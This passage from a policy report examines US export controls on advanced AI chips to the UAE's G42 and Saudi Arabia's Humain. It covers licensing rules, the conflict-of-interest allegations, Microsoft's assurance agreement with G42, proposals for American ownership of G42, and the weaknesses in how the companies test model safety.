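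Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked in the Trump and Biden administrations, expects the UAE to become a "backdoor for China". Eastland and King's *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* also reports his view that the sales will worsen the US shortage of AI chips. BIS says the rule will not compromise the construction of American data centres, and points to the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in them. But the rule has no protections for American customers like those in the January 2026 conditions for China.

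Several law firms describe a more modest change. Squire Patton Boggs argues that press reports overstated it, because the rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the licence requirements in place. In the firm's view, an Emirati company that is not on the list gains nothing from the move to A:5. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also stresses that only approved entities have access to the chips. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule a "meaningful liberalization", with some limitations.

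The law firms are right about the number of companies affected. Just Security claims that state-backed Emirati companies such as G42 can buy millions of chips, but G42 and Core42 were the only two such companies on the list in July. However, the law firms were advising exporters that might sell to any of thousands of Emirati companies, and frontier AI compute is much more concentrated. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are building and operating Stargate UAE, and all three can receive chips without a licence. The list is short, but it covers the companies most likely to hold very large numbers of chips.

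Emirati companies and officials present the rule as recognition of past work. G42 credits years of engagement with several American administrations and "world-class technology protection and compliance frameworks", but its statement includes no independent assessment of those frameworks. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) describes the UAE as one of the most steadfast American allies across six presidencies.

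Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate". Core42 says the upgrade will strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). That could prove true if Core42 voluntarily maintains strong controls or if closer cooperation gives American officials better information, but the rule requires neither.

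The case for ending individual licences is reasonable. The Commerce Department took months to approve the first 35,000 chips, a serious delay for hardware that becomes outdated so quickly. Checking a company thoroughly once may also reveal more than reviewing each order separately. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, told Bloomberg that it was good policy to keep countries that support American values within the American technology ecosystem. Feldman has a commercial interest, since G42 has sought to buy Cerebras chips, but the argument does not depend on it.

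These arguments support approving companies in advance, but they do not explain why BIS approved G42 without publishing what it had checked or requiring the company to keep reporting. The critics have the better case on that point, at least until BIS shows that the earlier conditions still apply under another agreement.

### How the administration decided

BIS put the rule into effect without asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows for such rules. It classified the rule as "not significant" under the executive order on regulatory review, and calculated that the rule would reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in paperwork. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, by contrast, called the rule one of the most consequential changes to any country's export control status in recent years.

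BIS's reasons were mostly about the alliance. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran. It also said that the UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. Its only argument about governance was that the UAE is a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and is committed to preventing diversion. BIS did not claim that G42 or the Emirati government would develop or use AI safely.

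Some officials apparently disagreed even about diversion. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. Its sources, all unnamed, were three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people familiar with the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, repeated the allegation in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August. Her letter relies on Politico's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. Warren asked for any analysis of the security risks and asked whether the Defense, Energy and State departments had taken part.

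Critics also suspect that private money influenced the decision. The president's sons Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump helped found the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of it days before their father's inauguration in January 2025, and the public learned of the purchase only a year later. The letter from Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cites reports that the family received about $187 million. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026) puts the president's own gain at $263 million.

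MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with USD1, a digital currency that World Liberty issues and designed to be worth one dollar. The deal brought the newly launched currency a lot of business, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). On the day BIS announced its favourable treatment of MGX and G42, Warren called the decision a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about it.

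Trump's side had already answered the general charge of a conflict of interest in February 2026, saying that his assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kessler later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. Kamlager-Dove, who had asked the question, said he did not answer about Lutnick.

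The trust is a weak defence, because two of Trump's children helped to found the company in which Sheikh Tahnoon invested. The evidence that the investment secured the chips is also weak. CNBC found nothing in the rule showing that the dealings influenced it. The first approval came ten months after the investment and gave G42 far fewer chips than it wanted. The July rule came another eight months later, and the UAE's support in the war with Iran could plausibly explain the timing instead.

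The approval is poor evidence that G42 can govern frontier AI, because G42 could have received it without anyone examining how the company tests its models. BIS's own account suggests that the administration was only rewarding a wartime partner.

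## Humain and the Saudi terms

The July 2026 rule lets Nvidia ship any number of chips to G42 without a US export licence, at least until April 2027. Saudi Arabia got no counterpart to that rule, so suppliers still need a licence for each sale of advanced chips to Humain. American officials therefore have more legal control over Humain than over G42, but they may know less about it, because Humain is newer and has made few public promises about its chips or models.

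### What Humain builds and sells

Humain started in May 2025 and works at almost every stage of the AI business, from building data centres and renting out computing time to offering models and finished products. Its consumer app, Humain Chat, runs on an Arabic language model called ALLaM 34B, according to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that the company also sells Horizon computers and a product called Humain One.

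At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are to run the machines, which leaves G42 responsible mainly for the site. Humain often runs the machines and is responsible for the site, so it would need to be good at both testing models and guarding server rooms.

In August 2026 Humain and the American chipmaker AMD began offering Saudi businesses a ready-made system called "AI in a Box". Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) names oil and gas, finance and manufacturing as the target industries. If the boxes contain controlled chips and customers take possession of them, each sale is a transfer to another user in the same country, and BIS may have to approve the customer as well as Humain.

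Nvidia is Humain's most important chip supplier, but not its only one. AMD and Humain have announced an investment of up to $10 billion in AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* (2026). Cisco supplies the networking that links AMD's chips. Arab News also lists Qualcomm, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Adobe as partners. "Partner" can mean a customer with a firm order or a company that has agreed to explore an idea, so the list does not reliably show how much Humain has bought. Buying from several American chipmakers does not weaken BIS's control, because a controlled AMD chip needs a licence just as an Nvidia chip does.

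One of Humain's largest projects is a planned 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. At the conversion rates used earlier for the Gulf projects, the site would hold 175,000 to 250,000 GB300 chips, five to seven times the number the Commerce Department authorised for Humain in November 2025. The site could also bring frontier training to Saudi Arabia before Humain can do any itself.

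### What was running by late 2026

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips authorised in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents (70–100 MW) | Humain received some in December 2025 |
| AMD chips with Cisco networking | Unclear | Running by August 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | Announced October 2026 |
| Data centre with xAI | 500 MW | Planned |
| All of Humain's planned capacity | More than 6,000 MW | Planned |

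Just Security reports that some Saudi government services use the Blackwell chips that arrived in December 2025. The state was therefore among the first users as well as the owner.

The AMD system uses MI355X chips. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the system serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". So Humain already sells remote access to customers abroad, and its know-your-customer checks matter now, well before the larger sites open.

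The 84 MW expansion would need roughly 29,000 to 42,000 chips, about as many as the entire November 2025 authorisation covered. Humain would probably need new licences for much of it. BIS may already have granted them without the public knowing, because it does not normally publish its decisions on individual applications. The public does not know which American company will use 50 MW of the new capacity, although BIS could require Humain's supplier to name it.

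Money is another limit. At Stargate UAE's planned cost of $30 billion for 1 GW, the 84 MW would cost about $2.5 billion. In November 2026 Humain signed financing deals with the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) values the deals at $667 million, which would pay for about 22 MW. Humain can borrow elsewhere and is preparing to sell shares to the public, but it has not announced the date or size of the offering.

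There are also reasons to doubt that Humain will soon train its own frontier model. According to Just Security, Humain executives offered ambitious plans but few specifics on a prominent Saudi podcast in May 2026, and some listeners mocked them online. Even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applying existing models over training new ones.

### Why each sale still needs a licence

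The licence requirement follows from Saudi Arabia's country group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of these groups, lists the kingdom in D:3 and D:4, which the UAE left in July 2026, but not in A:5, which the UAE joined. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) lists Saudi Arabia in the same two D groups. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar also remain in D:3 and D:4, so the UAE is the exception among the Gulf monarchies.

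The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the licence requirement for chips to the whole world on paper, but after May 2025 BIS enforced it only for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, as it explained in the Federal Register. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 but not in A:5 or A:6, so BIS kept enforcing the requirement there.

In November 2026 BIS removed the worldwide requirement from the regulations. Morrison Foerster explains that the same interim rule restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Little changed in practice for Humain, which needed licences both before and after the rule. But the requirement is now in the regulations themselves, whereas before it depended partly on guidance about which parts of a discarded rule BIS would still enforce.

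The interim rule also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS wrote no such exemption for Saudi Arabia. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, and xAI can do so in Abu Dhabi because BIS has approved it by name, but the chips for xAI's site with Humain need a licence.

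BIS could use that licence to impose a safety condition on an American developer's work in Saudi Arabia. For example, it could require xAI to have an outside assessor test any frontier model it trains there. BIS has no licence in Abu Dhabi to which it could add such a condition.

The rule on Chinese customers treats Humain and G42 alike. It requires a licence for chips that a seller knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or fewer than 600 chips at 21,000 TPP each, BIS's ceiling for case-by-case sales to China. A customer using stronger chips, such as the GB300, would reach it with fewer. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. G42's place on the list of approved entities does not exempt it, because the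 control is in Part 744 of the regulations.

### What the two governments signed

Trump received Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at the White House on 18 November 2025, and the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), describes the memorandum in one sentence, as giving Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) relied on that fact sheet for its account of what the memorandum allows.

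The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their joint statement, *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), calls it a historic step. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, quotes a passage saying the partnership "encompasses the supply of advanced" semiconductors. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reports that the partnership will use Saudi land, energy and geography to build AI clusters for local, regional and global customers.

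It is unclear how the memorandum and the partnership relate. The published descriptions of both cover supply, investment and the protection of technology, but not tests of AI models. The term "foreign influence" is too vague to enforce. A Saudi official could read it as a ban on Huawei equipment, while an American official could think it also covers Chinese engineers, customers or models.

The licence conditions have more legal force than the diplomatic texts, because breaking a licence condition violates American export law regardless of what those texts mean. The Commerce Department approved Humain's first 35,000 chips on the day of the signing, under the same unpublished security and reporting requirements as G42's.

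Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS or an independent assessor inspects the sites, or whether Humain has to report what its customers run. The department mentioned security and reporting but not safety. The conditions might still include something about models, but that wording is not evidence that they do.

BIS can punish a breach most severely by refusing the next licence, and Humain is more exposed to this than G42. Humain has announced that it wants 600,000 chips over three years, and the November approval covered about 6% of them. Under the interim rule, countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. A lower status is a bigger threat to the UAE, since Saudi Arabia has no favoured status to lose.

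### What Humain has promised

Humain's known undertakings are few, and none has the form of a published contract.

The only clear security commitment is in a Commerce Department statement of 19 November 2025, under which Humain must meet conditions that the public cannot read. G42 had at least described some of its precautions to journalists, including its screening of customers and staff.

Humain planned not to use Huawei chips in the hope of winning American approval, according to an October 2025 report by Crypto News Navigator, a weak source for such an important claim. Humain could change this plan without breaking any agreement, unless BIS has since made it a licence condition.

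Humain's pledge to avoid Huawei chips does not rule out other work with Chinese companies. In September 2026 the company released humain-m3, a large Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax. This may conflict with a broad reading of "foreign influence", depending on what access MiniMax's staff had to Humain's systems. It is unclear whose chips MiniMax used. If MiniMax does similar work on Humain's chips in future, the new control on remote access could apply.

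Humain does not appear to have made a public commitment comparable to a frontier safety framework. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks includes G42 but not Humain. Humain could have published one since, and a company can test its models carefully without publishing anything. Still, foreign officials have no known document to consult on which dangers Humain tests for or what result would make it delay a release.

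### The release of humain-m3

The new model is the best available evidence of how Humain handles safety in practice. It has 428 billion weights and a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of them for each word. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reports that the model's developers further trained a model from MiniMax's M3 line on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic text. Humain then offered it to developers, researchers and businesses through the Humain Node platform.

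Humain published some evaluation results, in which the model had the highest average score of the frontier models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure how well a model understands and reasons in Arabic, not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It is unclear whether Humain has published a model card (a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model) with results on those risks.

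Humain called the release a research preview, and it is unclear how much safety training and testing came before it. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A trillion tokens of further training change the weights throughout the model and can weaken those refusals, so MiniMax's original safety work may not have survived. The safety training and tests have to be repeated, in Arabic as well as in English and Chinese.

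In Humain's defense, a preview usually has fewer users than a full release. Dou also notes in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that the M3 line is open source. Anyone who wanted the original model's more dangerous abilities could probably have downloaded it without Humain's help, and American chip controls would not have stopped them.

Humain has no known rule for which safety tests a model must pass before businesses can use it. The harm may be small if the model has modest abilities, but the lack of a rule would be much more worrying at a company with several hundred thousand GB300 chips. Dividing the work between two companies adds another problem, because Humain might assume that MiniMax had tested for severe dangers while MiniMax assumed that its customer would. An export licence could settle this by making Humain responsible for testing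 any large model it offers, whoever trained it.

### Does licensing give Washington more assurance?

Suppose Humain and G42 each order 30,000 GB300 chips in January 2027. BIS would receive an application only for Humain's order. Before approving it, BIS can ask who will use the chips, inspect the site and check what happened to earlier shipments. It can also approve half the order and hold back the rest. The Defense and Energy departments can normally review such applications too, but the July rule gives them no stated role in adding companies to the UAE list.

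Requiring a new application for each order gives US officials a chance to correct mistakes in the previous one, an advantage that grows with each order. G42's approval could let it buy most of the chips it wants before US officials review it again.

Officials do not necessarily know more about Humain than about G42. G42 has negotiated with several American administrations, and the State Department has acknowledged progress on its secure computing environment. Humain was six months old when it received its first approval. Yet the Commerce Department gave both companies the same ceiling on the same day, one day after the crown prince's visit to the White House. Identical limits would be surprising if officials had judged each company on its record, and they look more like an attempt to treat two partners equally.

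Licensing also gives BIS only the chance to ask questions. Nothing requires it to ask about model safety, and its public statement does not indicate that it has. On security, Washington probably has more leverage over Humain than over G42, provided officials are willing to refuse an application from a company whose owner is chaired by the crown prince. Washington has the same leverage over Humain on safety but is not known to have used it, whereas G42 has at least published a safety framework.

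### Whether Riyadh will get the UAE's terms

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek a similar arrangement, and doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia can last. It does not report that Riyadh has requested one.

The forecast is plausible because licence-free access would make Humain's shares easier to sell and spare xAI and the unnamed American customer months of waiting. Riyadh could also use several of the arguments that worked for Abu Dhabi. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement during the crown prince's visit, and the White House presents Saudi Arabia as a partner that will take on more of the burden of regional security. BIS upgraded the UAE without claiming that the UAE would govern AI safely, so Saudi officials could reasonably ask why they should have to meet a higher standard.

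BIS ties the chip requirement to D:4, so removing Saudi Arabia from that group to help defence trade could also end the requirement for almost every Saudi buyer. BIS avoided this in the UAE by writing a separate requirement that exempts only listed entities.

An upgrade looked less likely by late 2026 than it had in July. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued the interim rule amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion to China, and a second Gulf exemption would attract the same scrutiny. Humain needs far more chips than it has permission to buy. As long as it does, BIS can ask for a published safety framework and outside testing in return for the next licence, an option it has lost with G42 until April 2027.

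## Microsoft's stake in G42 and the plan for US ownership

Until April 2027, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no licence through which it can set terms for G42's new chips. Apart from general export law, the remaining American influence over G42 is mostly commercial. Microsoft has a contract with the company and a seat on its board, and American investors may soon own much more of it.

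The US government can enforce an export rule against anyone who handles the chips, but a contract usually binds only the companies that signed it, and usually only they can enforce it. Shareholders can influence a company through votes and board seats, but nothing obliges them to use that influence for American security or the safety of AI models.

### The contract behind the investment

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake of undisclosed size in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) announced that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In exchange, according to GZERO Media, G42 could sell Microsoft's generative AI services. The deal followed G42's promise to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group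 told GZERO that the investment was meant to "box out Chinese investment" in Middle Eastern AI.

Microsoft may have more influence over G42 through Azure than through its board seat. Smith is one director on a board that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, but G42 would struggle to run its business if Microsoft suspended G42's access to Azure.

The two companies wrote their duties into an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, neither government is a party to it. Microsoft (2025) calls it a "binding framework between two private companies", drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. At the time, the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive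 technology.

Microsoft describes the agreement as making both companies meet or exceed American standards on four subjects:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer checks

Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, and must follow American regulations as they change. The agreement is also meant to work outside the UAE. The companies announced a joint project in Kenya in May 2024, and Microsoft mentioned Turkey and Egypt as possible later markets.

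The words "responsible AI" make the agreement broader than the published export rules, which do not cover model testing. But Microsoft has not published what G42 must do, so the phrase could refer to testing whether models help people make biological weapons, or merely to a policy against biased hiring software.

The text of the agreement is not public. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on Emirati courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology, though the article wrongly treats the two governments as parties. Since Washington did not sign the agreement, it probably cannot bring a claim unless the text allows it to.

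### Microsoft's licences and spending in the UAE

Microsoft still needed export licences for its own data centres in the UAE. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes a licence that the Biden administration approved in September 2024 for a facility Microsoft operates. According to Axios' unnamed sources, Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under American arms embargoes, including anyone working for an organisation with its headquarters in China. The licence also prohibited training models there for people from those countries. As reported, these conditions restricted who could use the chips but did not require tests of the models that permitted customers trained.

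Microsoft says it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If we cautiously assume that a GB300 has at least five times the computing power of the older A100, the new licences covered at most about 12,000 GB300s. Two months later the Commerce Department approved 35,000 GB300s for the Emirati company G42, roughly three times as much computing power as its American partner Microsoft had just been granted.

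Varma reports in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that Smith said Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions" for these approvals. Microsoft calls the safeguards "updated and stringent" but does not list them. It makes clear that it runs the chips itself, in "our datacenters". It uses them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers as well as its own.

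Running a model in a local data centre normally requires a copy of its weights there. In May 2024 Smith described exporting weights as a possible second phase of the G42 deal, with no firm timetable, and said the companies still had to work out how to protect them. Microsoft did not explain in its 2025 account which protection it chose.

BIS could punish Microsoft for breaking a licence condition, without needing a business partner to act. Since July 2026, however, Microsoft has not needed licences for new chips in the UAE. Its private agreement with G42 matters more now than when Microsoft signed it, because it covers subjects on which BIS no longer sets licence conditions for new deliveries.

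### Is Microsoft a good guarantor?

Members of Congress objected to the agreement early on. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on it, and he feared that the protections against Chinese espionage were inadequate. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate fully from China even after the Microsoft deal, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025).

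Critics can also argue that Microsoft's investments in the UAE might discourage it from penalising G42. The company plans to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, with a tenth going to the stake in G42 and about $10.1 billion to data centres and other infrastructure that it could not easily move. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. If Microsoft caught G42 breaking the agreement, it might well prefer to correct the problem quietly, and outsiders would probably never hear of the breach.

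Microsoft also wants to sell more AI services abroad. In July 2025 Smith warned Washington against new export controls that could hold back American companies and suggested expanding or copying the UAE deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He may be right about the controls, but a company that campaigns for fewer restrictions has a reason not to publicize failures in an arrangement it presents as a model.

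Microsoft replies that it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress on the agreement, changed the draft in response to their suggestions, and built a compliance system based on industry auditing standards. Its executives told Reuters that they would welcome a debate on a new legal framework for transferring AI technology. Smith expected the work to result in regulations that would apply "broadly and not just to Microsoft and G42".

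Microsoft also has its own reasons to be strict. A theft of model weights would damage it and the developers whose models it sells, and it could lose the trust of American officials after a scandal in Abu Dhabi. Its interests are fairly close to Washington's on theft and diversion. They differ much more when an Emirati agency pays for computing time and uses it to watch Emirati citizens, or when G42 trains a dangerous model without using Microsoft's technology. Microsoft might lose nothing in either case, and the second may fall outside the agreement.

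The contract is therefore a useful addition to government oversight but a poor replacement for it. Smith himself expects a broader regime, which supports this conclusion.

### Who runs the chips

How much an American partner can do about misuse depends on who operates the machines. Ownership of the building is weak evidence of who that is, because one company can own the site, another can own the chips, and a third can decide what runs on them.

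| Arrangement | Runs the machines | Decides what runs on them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-run | The American company | The American company and its customers | Microsoft's UAE data centres |
| G42-run for an American customer | G42 | The American customer | Capacity that Google and Microsoft discussed buying |
| G42-run for itself | G42 | G42 and its customers | G42 training its own models |

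When Microsoft runs the chips, it can see which accounts use them and can shut an account down. But under the 2024 arrangement, G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on the chips Microsoft managed, according to a summary of a New York Times report by Awesome Capital (2025). When G42 makes the sale, Microsoft has to rely partly on G42 to know who the final customers are.

Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42* reports that the Abu Dhabi government is to use a cloud service that runs on Microsoft's Azure. G42's subsidiary Core42 provides the service and deals with the government.

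Microsoft also depends on G42 for buildings. In November 2025 the two companies announced that Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, would deliver 200 MW of additional data centre capacity. The capacity would start coming online before the end of 2026, according to the announcement, which Zawya published. Microsoft can keep Khazna's staff out of the server rooms if Khazna acts only as a landlord, but it has to trust them or watch them closely if they also maintain the servers.

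G42 could also run chips itself and sell the computing time to American companies. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reports that in September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI about the Abu Dhabi campus. Google and Microsoft had made the most progress on buying capacity. An American customer would choose its own workloads and test its own models, but G42 would control the machines, so the customer's safety policy would not prevent theft by G42 staff.

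Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, does not exactly fit any of the rows. According to TNW, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries under G42's own approval would bring the first 200 MW online. G42 might therefore own chips that American companies run. Those companies would control daily use, but G42 could try to take the chips back in a dispute.

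American officials were most reluctant about chips that G42 would buy for itself. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that before the November 2025 approval they were weighing whether to allow direct sales to a company that Sheikh Tahnoun owns. Smith described Microsoft's own licence as a "first step" towards wider access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. The approval for G42 followed within weeks.

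With G42 in charge of both the machines and the workloads, no American company stands between the Emirati state and the chips. The Microsoft agreement may add little protection, because its reported customer checks apply to people using Microsoft's technology, and it is unclear whether they cover chips that G42 buys from Nvidia and uses with its own software. The July 2026 rule removed the limit on these purchases, over which Microsoft probably has the least influence.

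### The search for American owners

The July rule also gave G42 a reason to change its ownership. An Emirati G42 could still apply for a new approval, so Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) goes too far in saying that G42 must become an American company within nine months.

Within days, on 15 July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that Americans would own most of the company, but "some" could mean far less than half. Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that in early September G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars.

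According to another Bloomberg report that month, which TNW summarises, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were considering a new company in the United States as an alternative. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. The report relied on unnamed sources, and G42 has apparently not announced a buyer since.

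G42's shareholders already include Microsoft and another American company, the private equity firm Silver Lake, as well as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. G42's search for a new structure suggests that American investment alone was not enough to satisfy Washington.

### What "U.S. company" leaves undefined

Because BIS did not define "U.S. company", several readings are possible, and they would produce very different results.

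A test based on place of incorporation would be almost meaningless. A company called G42 USA has existed in Delaware since January 2025, according to The National (2025), but creating it did not change who controlled the group in Abu Dhabi. A test based on the location of headquarters would be stricter, though G42 could move its legal head office and a few executives while leaving its engineers and data centres where they are.

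G42 could also pass a test of share ownership without Americans controlling it. If twenty American funds each bought 3% of the company, Americans would own 60%, but Sheikh Tahnoun's side could keep the other 40% and remain by far the largest shareholder. It could also hold special shares with extra votes.

Under the strictest reading, US ownership would depend on who can appoint the board, dismiss the chief executive and veto important decisions. BIS already considers a local company's ultimate parent when it applies chip export controls to Chinese-owned businesses. Axios identifies G42's parent as Sheikh Tahnoun's private investment firm. If BIS took a similar approach here, the sheikh would have to give up control as well as shares.

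The approved list in the Federal Register names Group 42 Holding and Core42, so a new American company would presumably need its own approval. Even if G42 sold itself to Americans in March 2027, it might still need BIS to act before the deadline.

BIS would then have to decide whether to give an American G42 the wider privileges of the eight American companies on the list. Their approval extends to subsidiaries, whereas G42's entry does not name Khazna. Moving G42 into the American group would weaken oversight, because BIS would give up its only deadline for reviewing the company. TNW argues that ownership attracts G42 because it would not need renewing.

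### What American owners would change

Just Security expects American ownership to give the US government greater oversight of G42, but does not explain how. That depends heavily on the legal structure.

If American funds bought most of the existing company, US courts would have authority over the funds but not automatically over G42. A new American parent company would make a bigger difference, because a court could order it to produce documents it controlled, including many held by its foreign subsidiaries, and a congressional committee could summon its directors. Emirati secrecy laws might still prevent the local subsidiary from handing over the requested information.

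The public might learn little more about G42 under US ownership. A private equity firm does not have to publish much about a company it buys, and a listed buyer such as Microsoft would mainly have to disclose what mattered to its own shareholders. If G42 sold shares on an American stock exchange, it would have to disclose its accounts, main shareholders and important dealings with the other businesses of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun. Those disclosures would be a real gain in accountability because his public and private roles overlap so much.

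US export law already applies to G42 in Abu Dhabi, so American ownership would change its liability under that law less than it might seem. Morgan Lewis explains that an approved company can still be liable for conspiracy, evasion or helping someone else break the rules. The company also may not deal in controlled goods if it knows of a violation, and being aware that one is highly probable counts as knowing. An American parent would make penalties easier to collect, because more of the group's money and managers would be within reach of American courts. The parent's shareholders would usually risk only their investment.

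None of this would create a safety condition. American developers have no federal duty to test frontier models, so G42 would not take on such a duty by becoming American. New owners could demand testing, as Microsoft could today, but they could also decide it was too slow or expensive.

### What would stay in Abu Dhabi

Under American ownership, the data centres would still be in the UAE, where police could enter them and the state could cut their power. They could also still be attacked. American ownership did not protect Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE, which went offline in early March 2026 after Iranian attacks on data centres in both countries and were still offline when Just Security published its analysis that July.

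In 2024 the UAE's ambassador in Washington "personally intervened" to stop staff of the House committee examining G42's links with China from meeting the company, according to an unnamed congressional spokesperson in The Hindu's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. An American owner could order G42's managers to attend such a meeting, but they would still live and work in the UAE, and its national security adviser might tell them not to go.

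The same problem affects ordinary employees. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, and describes a labour market that depends on migration. Many engineers therefore need the state's permission to stay. An employee who reported a government agency's improper request to an owner in New York could lose their residence permit.

G42 would also keep its customers under American ownership. Il Foglio reports that critics fear G42 could lease computing power to Beijing, and American ownership would not by itself prohibit that. The controls on Chinese customers apply to both American and Emirati operators, but no equivalent control stops G42 from serving the Emirati government.

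## G42's safety framework and its record of delivery

G42 has voluntarily promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, which no American export rule requires. It published its Frontier AI Safety Framework (G42, 2025) on 6 February 2025, nine months after signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), whose signatories agreed to publish such a framework. Humain has no known equivalent framework.

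No outsider appears able to enforce the framework, so its value depends heavily on whether G42 does what it promised.

### What the framework requires

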